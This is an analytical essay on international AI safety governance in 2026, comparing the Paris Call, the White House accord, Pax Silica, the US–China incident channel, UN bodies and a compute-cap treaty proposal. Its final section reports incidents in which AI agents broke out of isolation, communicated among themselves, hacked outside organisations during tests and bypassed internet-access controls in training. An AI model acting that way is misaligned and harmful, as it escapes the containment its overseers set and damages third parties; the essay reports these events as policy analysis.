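On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, some by video, for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different list of six governments and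 ten companies. The call is open to new signatories.

The signatories committed to build a common framework for testing the most capable models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and keep them in a shared public repository. The tests should cover loss of control and misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

They also accept responsibility for what they build or regulate. Companies promise to disclose what their models can do and to have a way of shutting them down, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries.

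The last commitment is to share warnings about serious incidents. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, including company employees.

The promise about internal use is worth having, because a model could do harm before its developer sells it. But much of the text requires little that signatories weren't already doing. Companies must comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country with few standards. Outside evaluators will test models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". On incidents, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

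CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits, meaning that the signatories have not agreed on any capability or test result that would oblige them all to stop. In Seoul, each company had at least promised to set its own limit, and the obvious next step in Paris, two and a half years later, was to agree on common ones.

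The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic partly make up for the lack of an American one, since these companies build some of the most capable models. In this respect the call is stronger than the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. But a company can change its mind more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and the American government, which oversees OpenAI and Anthropic, made no promise in Paris.

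Google and Meta signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, together with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. The accord covers more of the leading American developers than the Paris Call does, though it is not a coalition of states.

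### Pax Silica

The American-led group Pax Silica has more power over AI than the Paris signatories but a different purpose. It began in December 2025, when officials from the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed a declaration on securing technology supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA (2026), the nine were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

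The declaration promises joint action against economic coercion and the theft and smuggling of AI technology. It also covers the ports, power supplies and networks the industry depends on. A News adds that the members will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, and cites a *Financial Times* report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

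Pax Silica resembles the clubs in Nordhaus's theory because its members hope for a benefit that outsiders lack, a dependable supply of chips and materials. But Nordhaus's club would make members pay a carbon price in return, while Pax Silica asks them to protect the technology. Published accounts of the declaration mention no obligation for members to test models or refrain from building dangerous ones.

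China objects to the group. Asked about the new declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Her complaint has some force. The State Department said at the launch that the group was not meant to isolate any one country, but the declaration criticises "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that American officials usually apply to China.

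The benefit to members may not be dependable either. The day after the signing, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Singapore had helped found Pax Silica. If membership doesn't protect a country from the leader's export controls, other countries have less reason to accept obligations in order to join.

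### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have their own group. It took shape during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, although President Trump had played down the idea. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him on 24 September as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". The same day, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi was urging safeguards, while Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials had just held a first dialogue, although they had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

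On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

The channel is supposed to stop an AI incident from turning into a security crisis. Suppose an American company's AI system broke into a Chinese ministry during a test that went wrong. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack, and an early call could save it from guessing. Both countries benefit from such a channel even if they barely trust each other, so it should be easier to agree on than a limit on AI itself. Yet VOA reported in mid-November that the channel was not operating, and the two sides were still relying on direct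 contact between senior officials.

Bessent raised expectations before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying in a speech that the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models before release.

The main result announced after Shenzhen concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told an interviewer both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If the two militaries followed such a rule, an unintended war would be less likely.

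But no written statement from the talks included the rule, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi's remarks are about keeping AI in general under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and leaves each strike to a machine, or that a commander must confirm every strike. It also reports that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands, so the newer understanding broadens an existing idea. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would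 work.

Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump had also told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two statements are compatible if he means a deal that only the two leaders write, but this would leave every other country in the position that non-nuclear states disliked in the 1960s.

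The two governments remain rivals. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the curbs to test the improvement in relations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that Xi may have been warm partly to prevent further export controls. If so, talks about AI safety could suffer whenever the chip dispute gets worse.

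### The United Nations

The universal track is slower and includes far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every UN member. The dialogue's first two sessions were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military uses or can make rules. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

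These bodies respond to a valid complaint that too few states take part in governing AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a paradox in which governments, companies and international organisations have produced hundreds of guides and principles, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important cooperation. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading initiatives outside the UN.

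Natorski also argues that companies and campaigners are visible in AI diplomacy, but that states still decide the agenda and the outcome. This is a reason to be cautious about the company signatures on the Paris Call. Most results of this diplomacy are soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce.

The UN panel might help the smaller groups by giving them an assessment of the risks that countries outside those groups accept. A rival can easily dismiss a warning from American companies or a French president. China has generally supported a role for the UN, and its experts' advice is close in substance to the Paris Call. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends comparable safety tests and joint reporting of incidents. One of its co-leaders is from a Beijing university and the other is from the University of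 Cambridge. The report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It also found a particularly clear gap in the exchange of information across borders.

Experts in rival countries want similar things, but many governments still lack the domestic systems that would produce warnings to share. An alert channel between two governments is of limited use if companies have no duty to tell their own governments when something goes wrong.

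### Appeals from inside the industry

Campaigners have mostly worked through open letters. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own letter. The Paris text mentions one public appeal, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", among the efforts that helped lead to it.

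Unlike the landmine campaigners, employees know how the systems work, would be hard for their employers to replace, and can give evidence when a company breaks a promise. The whistleblower channels in the Paris Call could make giving evidence safer, if governments set them up. But employees depend on the companies for their pay and often own shares in them. A letter also has no equivalent of the Ottawa Convention, a text that governments could sign within months. Employees can use a letter to press governments to negotiate, but somebody else has to supply a draft treaty and a deadline.

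Some politicians do notice these warnings. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about losing control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for Congress to ban the technology. But she is only one member, a ban would need a majority, and Meta had not signed the Paris Call.

This table compares what each group has promised with what would happen if a member broke its word.

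| Group | Members | Main promise | Announced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | 9 governments, 9 companies | Common tests, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | None |
| White House accord | 6 companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | None |
| Pax Silica | US and 9 partners that signed in San Francisco | Protection of technology and supply chains | None |
| US–China channel | 2 governments | Warnings of serious incidents | None |
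| Network of safety institutes | 10 founding members | Comparable testing methods | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | Assessments and discussion | Not applicable |

Countries gain from using the same tests and incident reports, so the lack of penalties matters less for these than it would for a promise to stop training a profitable or militarily useful model.

### Who has to be in the first group

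MIRI and the advocates of middle-power coalitions disagree about where a serious agreement should begin. Scher and colleagues start with the two leading powers, the United States and China. They argue that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A halt therefore has to include both countries from the start and everyone else eventually.

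Nearly all other countries are expected to follow once the United States and China agree. The two could offer them security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, partly because an agreement is easier to adjust when few governments have to approve a change. The council could later admit other countries with particular power over AI.

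The draft limits AI training by the number of calculations it uses, since the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit by the estimates Scher and colleagues use.

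Inspectors could check compliance because this much training needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Member governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the banned level in about two years. Cheating with one small hidden cluster would therefore be slow, though somebody could try to link many such clusters.

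Better methods are a harder problem because they let developers get the same ability from less computing. If these methods cut the computing required by two-thirds every year, a model that needed nine times the permitted amount would fall within the limit after two years. The draft therefore also restricts some research. Inspectors would have to look for banned research through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much less reliable than counting chips.

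The proposal fits Barrett's category of dangers that every capable state must refrain from creating, and it resembles the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty began. It would also let two governments decide how long eight billion people go without a technology that might cure diseases. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up the American lead, risks exposing secrets to inspectors and creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. For now, it is a written proposal that governments could adopt if they change their minds, in the way Friedman described.

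Advocates of middle-power coalitions don't want to wait for that. Letwin would begin an AI protocol without either power and expects them to join. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a more forceful approach, in which a growing coalition puts pressure on the superpowers to accept an agreement. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made a broader case at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, urging middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies that run giant data centres. Canada later signed the Paris Call.

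Their case depends on what middle powers can withhold other than computing power, because they have little of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of about 500 large AI computing clusters by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China about 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for everyone else. The study covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and both countries have built a great deal since, but the gap is too wide for small errors to matter. If all the middle powers stopped training large models, most of the danger would remain.

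Chip supply gives them a better argument. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies dominate the supply of some chipmaking chemicals and other equipment. Two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves. In principle, a few governments could cut off new supply to both powers.

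In practice they would find this very difficult. ASML's machines contain important American parts, and the American government has already used its influence to keep the most advanced ones out of China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are American allies, and Taiwan depends on American support against China. Unlike the nuclear suppliers, a government that refused ASML machines to American factories would risk its own defence as well as a sale. Stopping new machines would also not affect chips already in data centres. A coalition might slow the growth of computing power, but only after a few years, which could be too late.

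The Paris Call and Pax Silica each contain half of a possible policy. The Paris Call, which the Netherlands and Japan have signed, covers safety but doesn't mention withholding chips or equipment, while Pax Silica protects this supply without using it to enforce safety rules. Japan and Britain have signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, so they could at least ask Pax Silica to make access to chips conditional on outside testing. They would need American agreement, which is also MIRI's starting point.

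Markets may be a more realistic source of pressure. The European Union has already passed a binding AI law, and American companies want to sell to its 450 million people. A group of countries could require the same independent tests before a company sold its models in any of them, and the company would often find it cheaper to use one set of tests everywhere. But sales rules are hard to apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research or a government keeps for its army. This gap is serious if developers never release the most dangerous models.

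Middle powers also have more diplomatic freedom than the rivals, neither of which wants to join a group the other controls. Britain persuaded both rivals to sign at Bletchley Park, but France could not persuade either to sign the Paris Call three years later, so a neutral host cannot count on their agreement. Bessent's presence in the discussion suggests that Washington was willing to listen, and a host may not be able to achieve much more when the rivals would rather talk to each other.

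The two strategies can be pursued together. Middle powers could develop the tests, definitions and reporting systems that a deal between the two powers would need, and they can do so without permission. This work would not replace the deal itself.

### Whether the incidents changed anything

The summer of 2026 provided the first real opportunity to test the crisis account on AI. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that were communicating with each other although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had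 breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

In September another OpenAI agent got past controls on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused training of its most capable models.

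Governments and companies took many steps in the next few weeks. The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September, the announcement of the US–China channel followed on 25 September, and the White House accord came on 29 September. Most of these efforts grew out of earlier work, so the sequence is weaker evidence for the crisis account than it looks.

| Step in 2026 | Already under way before July | Likely effect of the incidents |
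|---|---|---|
| US–China channel, September | Talks in 2024, and a summit in May 2026 | Probably made it easier to agree |
| White House accord, September | Companies' promises in Seoul | Probably large |
| Paris Call, November | Summits since 2023 and the testing network | Some urgency, and more attention to incidents |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | Pax Silica, since December 2025 | Probably small |
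| Military AI understanding, November | The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons | Unclear |

The White House accord best supports the crisis account, because the Trump administration had resisted regulation and had no similar scheme of outside auditors. The Paris text also seems to reflect the summer's events. It calls for companies to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, where several of the incidents occurred, and to share news of "AI control incidents". But governments had discussed testing and loss of control since Bletchley Park, so the incidents at most raised the priority of these subjects.

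Trump's position is harder to explain. He wanted no change on 24 September but promised joint guardrails with Xi eight weeks later. KJZZ connects the second announcement with a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. His party had also just suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, in which voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. Any of these could have changed his mind, as could a wish to return from Shenzhen with a result.

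The incidents met only some of the conditions that Chatham House set for reform after a crisis. Their cause was clear, and institutes able to study them already existed. But the known harm fell mainly on a few companies and organisations, nobody is known to have died, and China did not suffer an equal shock. An optimist could say that governments have had a warning without great harm, which Bostrom thought might not happen with existential risks. But governments may instead conclude that companies can contain these failures by pausing for a few weeks, in which case the warning would do more harm than good.

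It is too early to say whether any of these groups has made AI safer. A fair judgement would require evidence that a developer delayed a model because of a shared test, or that one government warned another of an incident in time, and membership figures from a text that is a few weeks old don't show either. Six American companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, which will give outsiders something more definite to check if the companies let the auditors publish their findings. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could start by putting the incident channel into operation.
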